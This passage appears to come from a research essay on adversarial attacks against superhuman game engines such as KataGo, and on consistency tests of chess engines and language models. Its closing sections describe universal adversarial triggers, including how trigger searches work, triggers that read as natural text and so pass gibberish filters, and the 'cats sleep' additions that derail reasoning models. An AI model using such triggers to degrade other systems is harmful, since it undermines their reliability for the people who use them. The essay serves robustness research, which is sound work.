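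Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on the strongest KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They found two new versions of the ring attack and a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away stones for nothing. The adversaries used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
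|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Ring with a new inside shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Ring with a new inside shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

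Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, so by that estimate it was superhuman in all of these losses. But the percentages do not show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and against different networks.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. KataGo's training between December and May used about 8,000 processor-days, mostly to improve its general playing strength. The adversary from 2023 then needed about 290 more processor-days of training to learn the larger ring and beat the May 2024 network.

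*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that finding new attacks took more computing than attacking KataGo before it had any defence. This is true of the totals, since the adversary with the larger ring had trained for about 3,700 processor-days in all, compared with 2,200 for the original. But an attacker who already has a working adversary needs only the extra training, which so far has taken little computing.

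### What the new rings look like

The new attacks resembled the old one. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the December 2023 network had 65,536 visits. The adversary placed a group in the centre, KataGo loosely encircled it by about move 98, and the adversary then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured it seven moves later. The main new feature was a particular pattern of cuts among the stones inside the ring.

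In a game against the May 2024 network, the adversary staked out a much wider area, so KataGo's ring was larger too. By the time KataGo closed the ring with move 198, the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 233. The adversary had also connected its own stones on the outside, giving them more liberties, which may have lengthened the trap.

Pelrine learned to play both versions by hand against the December 2023 network. With the version that uses cuts, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. He thinks the trick was to disguise the final threat to the ring. In his winning game, the move that made the ring impossible to save also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. So a year of extra training on rings had made KataGo harder to beat this way, but an expert amateur could still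 do it.

### Two stones given away

The gift attack does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned to use rings, and training it against the December 2023 network for another 1,700 processor-days. They hoped that the earlier starting point would encourage it to explore.

The attack relies on superko, a Go rule that prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has one stone in a space that the adversary nearly surrounds. KataGo adds a second stone beside it, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone. Normally KataGo would capture that stone in return. But this would put the board back as it was before KataGo added its second stone, so the version of the rule in these games, positional superko, forbids it. (A looser version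 forbids a repeat only when the same player is to move, and would allow the recapture.) KataGo has to play somewhere else, which gives the adversary time to make a second eye and save a group that should have died.

In the game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it first offered two stones, which did no harm. At move 344 it offered two stones again, next to a large dead group that by then had one eye, and the adversary revived the group. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

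Giving the stones away gains KataGo nothing under any version of the rule. Tseng and colleagues find this strange because the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. However, that input describes the current position, and the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away, so the network has to predict the ban.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape in the gift attack is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the rule never applies, so giving up the stones is harmless. When he switched superko rules, the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change. His best guess is that the network "overgeneralizes", having learned that the shape is safe and that the rule can be ignored, but not the one combination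 in which both are wrong.

The gift blind spot differs in kind from the ring one. Large rings are rare, but the gift shape is common and only the exception is rare. The gift mistake is also local, two or three moves deep, so the network doesn't have to carry a count a long way around a group. That makes the mistake hard to attribute to the liberty-counting problem that Wu suspects in rings. Proposition (a), that self-play visits too few kinds of position, can explain it only in the sense that self-play rarely produces the exception. The view that training for average performance leaves rare errors in place explains it equally well.

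Because the mistake is shallow, more search mostly prevents it. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit, but at 256 and 512 visits KataGo did not offer him the stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to limit rings to a small part of KataGo's training because most users want a strong engine for ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger share on the June 2022 network, which had never trained on ring positions. The network played 18% of its training games against the current adversary, 225 times the share Wu started with, and the rest against itself. It trained until it stopped improving against that adversary. Then the adversary trained against the improved network until it won most games again or used up its computing budget. They ran this cycle nine times.

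At 256 visits, the engine soon beat each new adversary more than 95% of the time, though rarely 100%. It also still beat all the earlier ones, which counts against the prediction that a convolutional network would forget how to defend against one ring as it learned the next. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the engine's training data, which kept games from every earlier round.

However, the adversary always found another version of the ring. The versions differed in size, position and especially the shape of the stones inside the ring. Human players find these differences subtle and the defences about equally easy, but the engine's defence did not carry over smoothly from one version to the next. The final adversary, whose rings tended to have a very small group inside, beat the final engine in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including all the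 earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as training the engine.

That adversary had taken part in the whole contest, so the researchers also tested the final engine against a new one. They took the same early version of the original adversary that had led to the gift attack and trained it against the final engine alone. It again learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% of the engine's training compute. After 500 processor-days it was already winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, reaching that level sooner than the original adversary did against an undefended KataGo.

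However, the new adversary won only 4% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. Another adversary, which started from the fully trained original, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed against deeper search. The original adversary, by contrast, had soon learned to beat KataGo with a lot of search once it could beat it with a little. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo when it searched deeply, at least against attackers with limited training.

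They also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network, where the process had started, beat the final engine in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Playing against a bizarre opponent took training time away from normal Go, and Tseng and colleagues accepted this because they cared more about robustness.

These results fit poorly with the strong form of proposition (a), which predicts that training on enough ring positions would remove the blind spot. KataGo learned the rings it practised and stayed weak against unfamiliar ones, much as AlphaZero did with chess fortresses. Practising in 18% of games over nine rounds is a lot for an idea that a beginner can learn from one diagram, although a supporter of (a) can always answer that the training still had too few kinds of ring.

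### Replacing the convolutional network

If data alone did not fix the problem, the network's design might still be the cause. Gleave's team had earlier tried the simplest design change, letting each layer process a larger patch of the board, but the problem did not improve. Gleave called this weak evidence because a network with larger patches may still rely on local patterns. The test networks had also been trained on KataGo's old games instead of games they played themselves.

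Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch, so that information would not have to travel from stone to stone. They kept KataGo's training recipe almost unchanged, and the transformer learned only from games against itself. Training took 563 processor-days, about a fortieth of what the June 2022 KataGo network needed.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computation per move. According to *Vision transformer*, it still reached about the level of the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

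The transformer lost to Li in the Flying Dagger, an opening that KataGo had needed extra positions to learn. The transformer had not been trained on extra positions for that opening, and it went wrong early and never recovered. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, and the transformer won by four points. The two engines have different designs but were both weak in this opening without the extra training, which suggests that the weakness comes from narrow self-play data.

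The transformer failed on rings as KataGo had. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After extra training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits by crowding the board and building small groups inside the ring. In one game, the transformer captured the group inside its ring, which should have saved the ring. The adversary built another group in the empty space and captured the ring 80 moves later. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits.

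### What the transformer test rules out

The experiment shows that an engine can misjudge rings without a convolutional network. *Vision transformer* concludes that this rules out convolution as the root cause, which goes slightly too far. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where no ring can be very long, so the distance that information has to travel cannot be the whole explanation. The commenter who had blamed convolutions conceded that he seemed to be wrong, although he thought the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Wu answered that it was still a ring attack.

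However, Wu had blamed both the rarity of rings and the network's way of counting, and the experiment changed only the network. A transformer can learn a better method, but its self-play games would not have trained it to, so it might well have learned a different shortcut with the same flaw. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

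The result also doesn't show whether the cause is self-play or deep learning in general, the two possibilities the paper has left, because every engine it tested was a neural network that learned by self-play. Separating the two would require a strong Go network trained on data from another source.

### A network that mixes both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Ju and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, comes close to providing one. It combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The team first compared small networks on a 9-by-9 board, each trained on a million self-play games. Against a set of KataGo networks, an all-convolutional version won 54.6% of games and an all-transformer version won 39.9%. The best mixture, with one transformer block after every two convolutional ones, won 60.8%.

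To save computing on the full board, they trained on a million human games between strong players on Tygem, an online Go server. They trained an all-convolutional network and a mixed one on the same games, so the comparison tests the design with the data held fixed.

They then tested both on 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo. Each network estimated who would end up owning the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. The worst possible score is 4, and a network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would score 1. So the convolutional network tended to be confidently wrong. The mixed network did about as well on average as always answering 0, though it probably judged some rings correctly and others badly.

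The two networks also played 720 games against the original adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. The mixed network's lead in ordinary games was only about seven percentage points, which is too small to explain this difference.

Ju and colleagues found a similar gain for ladders. They froze each network and trained a small component to predict from its internal values whether the chased stones would escape. The predictions were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one, which supports the idea that ladders are mainly a problem of network design.

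Design therefore seems to matter for rings too, but it is hard to tell how much protection the mixed network has, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's retrained networks also held up well against the old adversary, then lost to it after it had trained a little more. The mixed network's 24% loss rate is best read as a minimum, since the attack was aimed at a different network.

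The convolutional network in this experiment is also relevant to proposition (a), because it had never trained on a self-play game and still lost most of its games from positions with a ring.

### Too few rings, or too little learned from each?

Wu and Tseng's group agree on the facts but interpret them differently. Wu doubts that much can be learned from the particular ring each adversary tends to use. Nothing pushes an adversary to keep searching once it finds a ring that works, so its choice is fairly arbitrary. The number of possible fights is vast, and Wu lists some of the ways they can vary: the size of the ring; whether it has a large eye, a small one or none; whether its stones are solidly connected; whether the group inside is alive, dead or unsettled; whether the ring is racing to capture another group or trying to make eyes; and how many liberties each group has.

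By a rough count, three kinds of eye, two kinds of connection, three states for the inside group and three kinds of fight give 54 combinations. Adding four ring sizes and five liberty counts for each of two groups brings the total to 5,400, and this leaves out most of the complications Wu mentions, such as rings inside rings. Fights between ordinary groups are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well because they come up all the time. According to Wu, the network does not transfer enough of what it learns from these fights to rings.

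Tseng and colleagues emphasize that failure to transfer. Their engines had trained on plenty of examples decided by a ring and still did not learn a concept that amateurs learn easily. There may be thousands of kinds of ring fight, but an amateur could have beaten nearly all the ring attacks the researchers found with one simple plan, capturing the stones inside the ring in time. An engine that had learned this plan would not need an example of each kind.

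The evidence favours Tseng and colleagues on this point, though the disagreement is partly about degree. How many examples a network needs depends on how much it learns from each one, so "too few rings" and "poor generalization" can describe the same failure. But if Wu is right, training on a large and varied enough collection of rings should eventually fix the problem, while no collection may ever be large enough if the cause is the way the network learns.

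Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that Wu's approach could work. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so they suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks and then training against many more of them. They also suggest letting the engine keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

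Extra search helps an engine less against strong adversaries than against a copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly an engine pulls ahead of its copy when only one of the two gets more visits. Against their strongest adversaries, all the defended engines improved more slowly than that as their visits increased.

Wu's work on 9-by-9 Go is a less extreme example of long training on narrow data. He trained one of KataGo's networks for several months only on that board, from a wide range of starting positions that included many it had misjudged. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the result is much stronger on 9-by-9 boards than the main networks. But Wu says in the Go Magic interview that it is still easy to wander into side variations where the network estimates that one player has about a 70% chance of winning, when perfect knowledge would give a certain win,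 loss or draw.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay" and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the rings it used to get wrong. But he also says that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions. The interview is undated, so it may describe the engine before its latest change.

Volunteers were still donating computing power to KataGo's public training run in 2025. The project announced a new version of the software on its training website that June, and contributors had recently added networks for unusually large boards.

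The bigger change came in the summer of 2026, when KataGo released networks based on transformers. The release notes reportedly describe them as generally much stronger than the older design for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues had found the opposite with their transformer, which was weaker for the computation it used, so the details of the design clearly matter. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, announced in *Transformers are here* that its servers had already switched to the strongest of the new networks, and claimed "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This is a seller's claim about ordinary games and does not mention rings.

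An engine's margin over strong humans in normal play is a poor guide to this weakness. According to a forum comment from 2026, the top professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one while taking a two-stone handicap, apparently without using this kind of attack. Pelrine, who did use it, had won after giving a KataGo-based program nine stones.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new networks yet. Their design can use information from the whole board, and they have most likely benefited from several years of training on ring positions. No earlier test has combined the two in a strong engine. The old adversary will probably do badly against them. But with more training, it has recovered against every strong engine that resisted it so far, so a new ring that beats these networks is still more likely than not.

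## Whether training on human games prevents blind spots

KataGo trained by self-play and saw very few rings of stones, and either could explain its blind spot. Testing a Go network trained on human games would help to separate the two explanations. If that network judged rings correctly, self-play would seem to be the cause. If it also misjudged them, the cause would be the rarity of rings in Go games, whoever played them, or the network itself.

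### Rings are rare in human games too

A large ring in real danger is so rare in professional Go that commentators treat a notable case as news. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that professional games contain too few natural examples to train a network on, and that he could add rings to KataGo's training partly because the adversary made them easy to generate.

By a rough calculation, human games would give a network few examples of large rings in danger. AlphaGo trained on 30 million positions from human games, or about 150,000 games at 200 moves each. If such rings were as rare in those games as Wu thinks they are in natural play, they appeared in fewer than 150. Wu reported that KataGo's judgment of rings shifted dramatically after two months in which a few tenths of a percent of its games had started from such positions. He took this as a sign that the natural rate had been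 far too low to teach the network anything. The rate in human games is probably similar.

The rest of the human record doesn't help much either. Wu thinks KataGo counts liberties by keeping a running total. In natural play, that total almost always matches the correct count, so a network trained on a million human games could learn either the wrong rule or the right one.

Human games do have the advantage of more trustworthy results. A strong human opponent would usually notice that a ring was in danger and capture it, while a copy of the engine would leave it alone. Self-play corrects this slowly. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says that KataGo's retrained network had mostly learned to judge rings a few moves before their capture. He expected it to take several more versions of the network for the learning to reach earlier positions. A human game would show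 the whole sequence at once, but strong players seldom let a ring get into that much danger.

### What amateurs know

Amateurs have also seen few endangered rings, but they handle them much better. Go players call a ring a two-headed dragon if it lives even though its eyes would be false in an ordinary group. The stones around each eye connect the long way round the loop, so the opponent cannot cut them off. A player can learn this from one diagram and a sentence of explanation, but game records contain neither.

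People also pass on the attack and the defence by describing them. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell novices how to defend. One participant in RobertJasiek's thread says a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club player, had reported using the attack successfully about two months before the news of Pelrine's wins.

This is not a controlled comparison, because the people in these stories knew there was a trick to look for. The best evidence about players who had no particular warning is the adversary's month on the KGS server, where the public beat it often enough to leave it with a beginner's rank. But some of those opponents may have won because they never built a ring, not because they would have judged one correctly. Wu also points out in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that many ordinary capturing races remain hard for professionals after a lifetime of study.

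Still, the contrast suggests that the useful part of human experience is the explanation. Proposition (b), that broad human data would leave fewer blind spots, is therefore more plausible for a model trained on writing about Go than for one trained only on human moves.

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol's 78th move

AlphaGo, the best-known Go program whose training began with human games, collapsed in the fourth game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Lee, who had lost the first three games, played a surprising move in the centre at move 78. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move. He said the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate plunged only at move 87 (quoted in WFAE, 2016). AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

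The late drop resembles KataGo's estimates just before it loses a ring. But whether the human games failed to protect AlphaGo depends on which part of the program learned from them. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, described the training in a talk at Leiden University that June. A viewer's notes on the talk, posted in a thread started by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, give these figures.

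| Stage of training | Material | Time on 50 graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, first stage | 30 million positions from games by players ranked 5 dan or higher on KGS | 4 weeks |
| Policy, second stage | Games against itself | 1 week |
| Value | 30 million games against itself | 1 week |

The value network, which wrongly estimated a 70% chance of winning, learned from self-play. Human games had shaped it only indirectly, through the policy that played the self-play games. AlphaGo's collapse is therefore weak evidence against human data as a source of good judgment, but it does show that starting with human moves was not enough to keep a later stage of self-play from leaving blind spots.

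David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, blamed self-play after the game. In remarks that beSUCCESS published, he said that because AlphaGo improves by playing itself, it is hard to say where the holes in its knowledge will be, and that it is "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone".

Huang was less definite. His slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The right answer may have been too deep for the search to reach, or the value network may have trained on too few similar positions. The second cause applies proposition (a), the claim that self-play visits too few kinds of position, to a single game. More human games might not have supplied the missing positions, since professional commentators also found Lee's move brilliant and unexpected.

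By the time of the talk, AlphaGo's latest version answered the move correctly, which the viewer who took the notes understood to be mostly the result of more training. Silver later said much the same about the program's mistakes in general. DeepMind's researchers collected 100 positions in which the program had "delusions", their term for persistent errors in judging a position. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Silver says that AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, got all 100 right. When the researchers restarted training from new random numbers, AlphaZero corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

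The program trained without human games did better on the positions that had fooled the program trained on them, which counts against the idea that human games prevent blind spots. Silver, quoted in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, argues more generally that a system can get rid of its errors only if it can correct them itself, and that more rounds of learning from play let it do so.

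However, the 100 positions showed mistakes that people at DeepMind had already noticed. A program can correct all of them and still make others that nobody has collected. The engines that Wu tested on rings, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, all used AlphaZero's method and trained on a great many games, but they still misjudged the rings. More self-play evidently corrects mistakes that one copy of the engine will exploit in the other, but it did not correct this one.

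AlphaGo is a poor test of the ring problem because nobody seems to have published its evaluation of a large ring, and Lee's win came from a different kind of position.

### Networks that only imitate people

A network trained only on human games would be a cleaner test, and KataGo's developers have made one that anyone can download. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes the Human SL network, released in July 2024, which learned from many human games to predict the moves of players of every rank. The release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, adds that users can set it to imitate players of a given strength, or professionals from a given year as far back as 1800.

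Nobody seems to have published a test of this network on rings, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take the positions in which KataGo missed its last chance to save a ring, and check how much probability the human network gives to the saving moves at different ranks. If proposition (b) holds even for bare game records, the human network should find those moves at about the rank where real players do, and KataGo's ordinary network from before the ring training should miss them.

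Playing normal games against the human-like version of KataGo would not show whether training on human games prevents blind spots. According to KataGo's release notes, the human network usually runs alongside the ordinary one, so either network could cause a mistake about a ring. The human network could be used alone, but it imitates weak players when set to do so, and an imitation of a 5-kyu player should include that player's mistakes. A loss would then suggest general weakness unless the same network, at the same setting, beat players who can handle rings.

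Ju and colleagues came closest to the missing test with a convolutional network that learned only from human games. It still lost most of its games to the original adversary from positions with a ring. Those positions were winnable, because the mixed network usually won from them. General weakness does not easily explain the losses, since the adversary plays ordinary Go like a beginner. This is the strongest evidence that human moves alone do not prevent the blind spot. It does not show that they make no difference, because Ju and colleagues did not run the same trial on a self-play network of the same size and design.

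Other engines provide little evidence. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy among those vulnerable to the attack, but it does not specify how much either learned from human games. If one of them started from a large human collection, its failure would be further, though weaker, evidence that human games don't prevent blind spots, because later self-play could have replaced what it learned from people.

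Human material has helped KataGo when people used it to choose starting positions for self-play, as with the hard problem from 1713. But those people already knew where the engine was weak. A large collection of ordinary games does not show where the weaknesses are, and training a network to imitate those games gives no extra weight to the few that are relevant to them.

### AlphaStar's human start

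DeepMind combined human games with a defence against exploitation in AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, the network first learned the basic strategies people use by imitating anonymised games between human players. After this training alone, it won 95% of its games against the strongest standard computer opponent it was tested on, which played at roughly the level of a human in the game's middling "gold" league.

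The next stage was a league of programs that played one another. New members branched off from old ones over hundreds of rounds, and some learned strategies that countered the others. For its matches against professionals, DeepMind used a mixture of agents from the league instead of only the latest one. A mixture is harder to exploit than a single program because an opponent can't prepare for one fixed way of playing. KataGo's adversary was able to do that because it played against a frozen copy.

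DeepMind later announced (2019) that the final league started only from agents that had learned from human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper on the program, reports that AlphaStar then ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's factions.

AlphaStar's ranking cannot show that training on human data made it more robust. The ranking measures average results against people who were playing normally, and KataGo's average results were even better at the time an amateur beat it. Testing AlphaStar for a comparable weakness would require freezing one of its agents and training a new opponent against it for as long as necessary. No outside test of this kind appears to have been published.

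If AlphaStar proved robust, it would be hard to tell whether the human games or the league was responsible, since DeepMind used both to train it. The league is the more obvious candidate, because some of its agents were trained specifically to beat other agents, while the human players in the recordings were trying to beat each other.

### Being a good partner is a different test

Training on human data has worked better in games where a program must cooperate with people. In Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen, agents that trained only with copies of themselves have cooperated badly with human partners, and training that included human play has helped. A similar problem has appeared in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players form and break alliances. A program that learns by itself can settle on ways of signalling and cooperating that no human group uses.

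These results are not evidence about blind spots, because the human partner in Overcooked is not looking for a flaw, although in both cases an agent does well with its own copies and badly with someone else. If two copies of a program always pass onions across the left side of the counter, a person who waits on the right will get no onions, and the meal will be late. Neither habit is wrong, and the program only has to learn which one people have, which it can do from recordings of people.

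A perfect Go player would not need to learn human habits. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent could exploit a player who always made the best move, whether or not the opponent played like a human. Human games can help an imperfect engine by showing it positions it would otherwise miss, but they don't teach it a convention it needs. Success with human partners in Overcooked therefore gives no reason to expect resistance to an attacker in Go.

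Training on human games might even make blind spots worse. An agent that expects its opponent to play like a person could be badly prepared for one that does not. The adversary that beat KataGo does not play like a person, so a network trained on human games would have seen almost nothing like it.

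## Whether broadly pretrained models withstand a search for errors

Go networks that learned only from human moves still misjudged rings, so proposition (b), that broad human data would leave fewer blind spots, has to be tested on models that have learned from all kinds of human writing. Such a model would need to be searched for errors as hard as Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. Nobody seems to have searched both kinds of system equally hard, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran the same kind of test on both a chess engine and language models.

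### Catching a model in a contradiction

Fluri and colleagues tested models without an answer key by writing down rules that correct answers must obey and looking for answers that broke them. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

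The main chess engine they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which examined 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The researchers gave it pairs of positions that should have the same score. For example, rotating the board 90 degrees should not change the score if there are no pawns and neither player can castle.

| Pair of positions | Pairs tested | Scores differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
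|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, before and after turning or reflecting it | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Same position with the two players' roles swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but in a few cases it favoured one player on a board and the other on an equivalent board. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

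Boards without pawns, which are rare in master games, produced the most failures. A shortage of such positions in self-play may explain this, as proposition (a) would predict. But Leela also contradicted itself in the other checks, which used positions from a chess database. So did Stockfish, another superhuman engine, even with an evaluation function that human experts had designed by hand. Narrow self-play data cannot easily explain that, and the limits of search probably account for some of the errors.

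Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. In its first run, a program that kept altering boards to make Leela's contradictions larger found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of boards, compared with 0.01% of boards picked at random.

The researchers tested language models on predictions about the future. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered 380 questions in 1,220 variants, reasoning step by step before each answer. The researchers asked each question several times and used the median answer. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1. For example, giving an event and its opposite a 65% chance each scores 0.3. The table shows how often the score was above 0.2.

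| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo broke it | GPT-4 broke it |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The scoring makes the last rule, Bayes' rule, easy to break. The rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and the score is the square root of the difference between the two products. If a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, A given B 70%, and B given A 60%, the products are 0.35 and 0.30, and the score is already 0.22. Randomness does not explain most of the contradictions, because the researchers found less than a fifth as many serious contradictions when they repeated identical questions as when they reworded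 the questions.

The legal test used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. The researchers made ten altered copies of each record, some better and some worse, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. It granted one suspect bail only after the researchers added a felony to the record.

They also tested a smaller pretrained language model that they had trained further to recognise human-rights violations in court cases. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the model's decision. When they reworded the fact it gave most weight to, the model reversed half of its findings of no violation. As with Leela, a directed search found far more errors than random sampling.

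GPT-4 contradicted itself much more often than Leela, but this does not show that broad data made it worse, because the tasks and thresholds were unrelated. GPT-4 was also not a strong forecaster, so its contradictions partly reflect general weakness. Leela's are closer to blind spots because Leela is superhuman at chess.

### Do newer forecasters still contradict themselves?

Two of the same researchers later repeated the forecasting test on eight newer models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculates how much a gambler could be sure of winning. If a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a gambler who bets against both makes a profit whichever wins.

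They counted a failure when the guaranteed profit was at least as large as it would be for a model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, failed on 58% of pairs of opposite questions from forecasting websites and 56% of reworded questions. It did better when one event implied another, failing on 27% of those pairs.

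The 58% is not comparable with GPT-4's 10.9% because the new threshold is stricter, especially for very likely or unlikely events. Under the paper's formula, a model fails if it gives an event a 1% chance and its opposite 96%. Models that forecast more accurately also tended to be more consistent, so general improvement seems to help.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until a gambler could no longer profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not reliably become more accurate. Similarly, training KataGo on particular rings did not reliably protect it against others.

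Forecasting systems that answer each question separately still commonly break elementary rules of probability, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). Such a system might give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. The paper reports that comparing the model's reasoning on related questions and using it to reconcile the answers improves both consistency and accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which extra training reduced such contradictions.

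Part of the difficulty is that the model answers each question in a new conversation and cannot see its other answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one conversation as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate ones. Leela also evaluated each board separately, so the test was equally strict for both.

### One sentence, many wrong answers

A contradiction proves that a model is wrong somewhere, but it gives an attacker nothing to reuse. The attack on KataGo was reusable because the same plan worked in nearly every game. The closest equivalent for a language model is a universal trigger, a fixed piece of text that makes the model fail on many different inputs.

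Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found words that greatly reduced models' accuracy when added to their inputs. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where it did follow from about 89% to below 1%. The search for this trigger used two models, but it also worked on a third, whose accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. In another task, adding three unrelated words before positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%.

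Most of these models were small and had learned a single task, so they are poor evidence about broad pretraining. Wallace and colleagues also found that the triggers matched biases in the task's training data, which suggests the models had learned shortcuts from a narrow set of examples. GPT-2, an early model pretrained on web text, is more relevant. A trigger made it produce offensive text whatever the user had written, and a trigger found on a small version also worked on a version about three times as large.

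These triggers often looked like nonsense, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that triggers can read like ordinary text and still work. A filter that blocks gibberish would not stop the natural-sounding ones.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied the idea to mathematics problems and much stronger models. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 is slow and expensive to question, so they ran the search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company. One language model suggested text to add to a problem, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and another model checked its answer. The search allowed up to 20 revisions per problem.

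V3 could solve 1,618 of the 2,000 problems without any added text. The search made it fail on 574 of them (35%), and R1 also failed on 114 of those altered problems. People then checked the problems by hand and found that about 60% still had their original meaning. R1 had got about 80% of those wrong. By these figures, the search found about 55 genuine errors by R1, or 3% of the problems it started from.

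The researchers picked three additions from these errors, choosing ones that did not depend on the problem. One was advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, one was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one was a question about whether the answer could be around 175. The researchers tested the additions on 225 problems.

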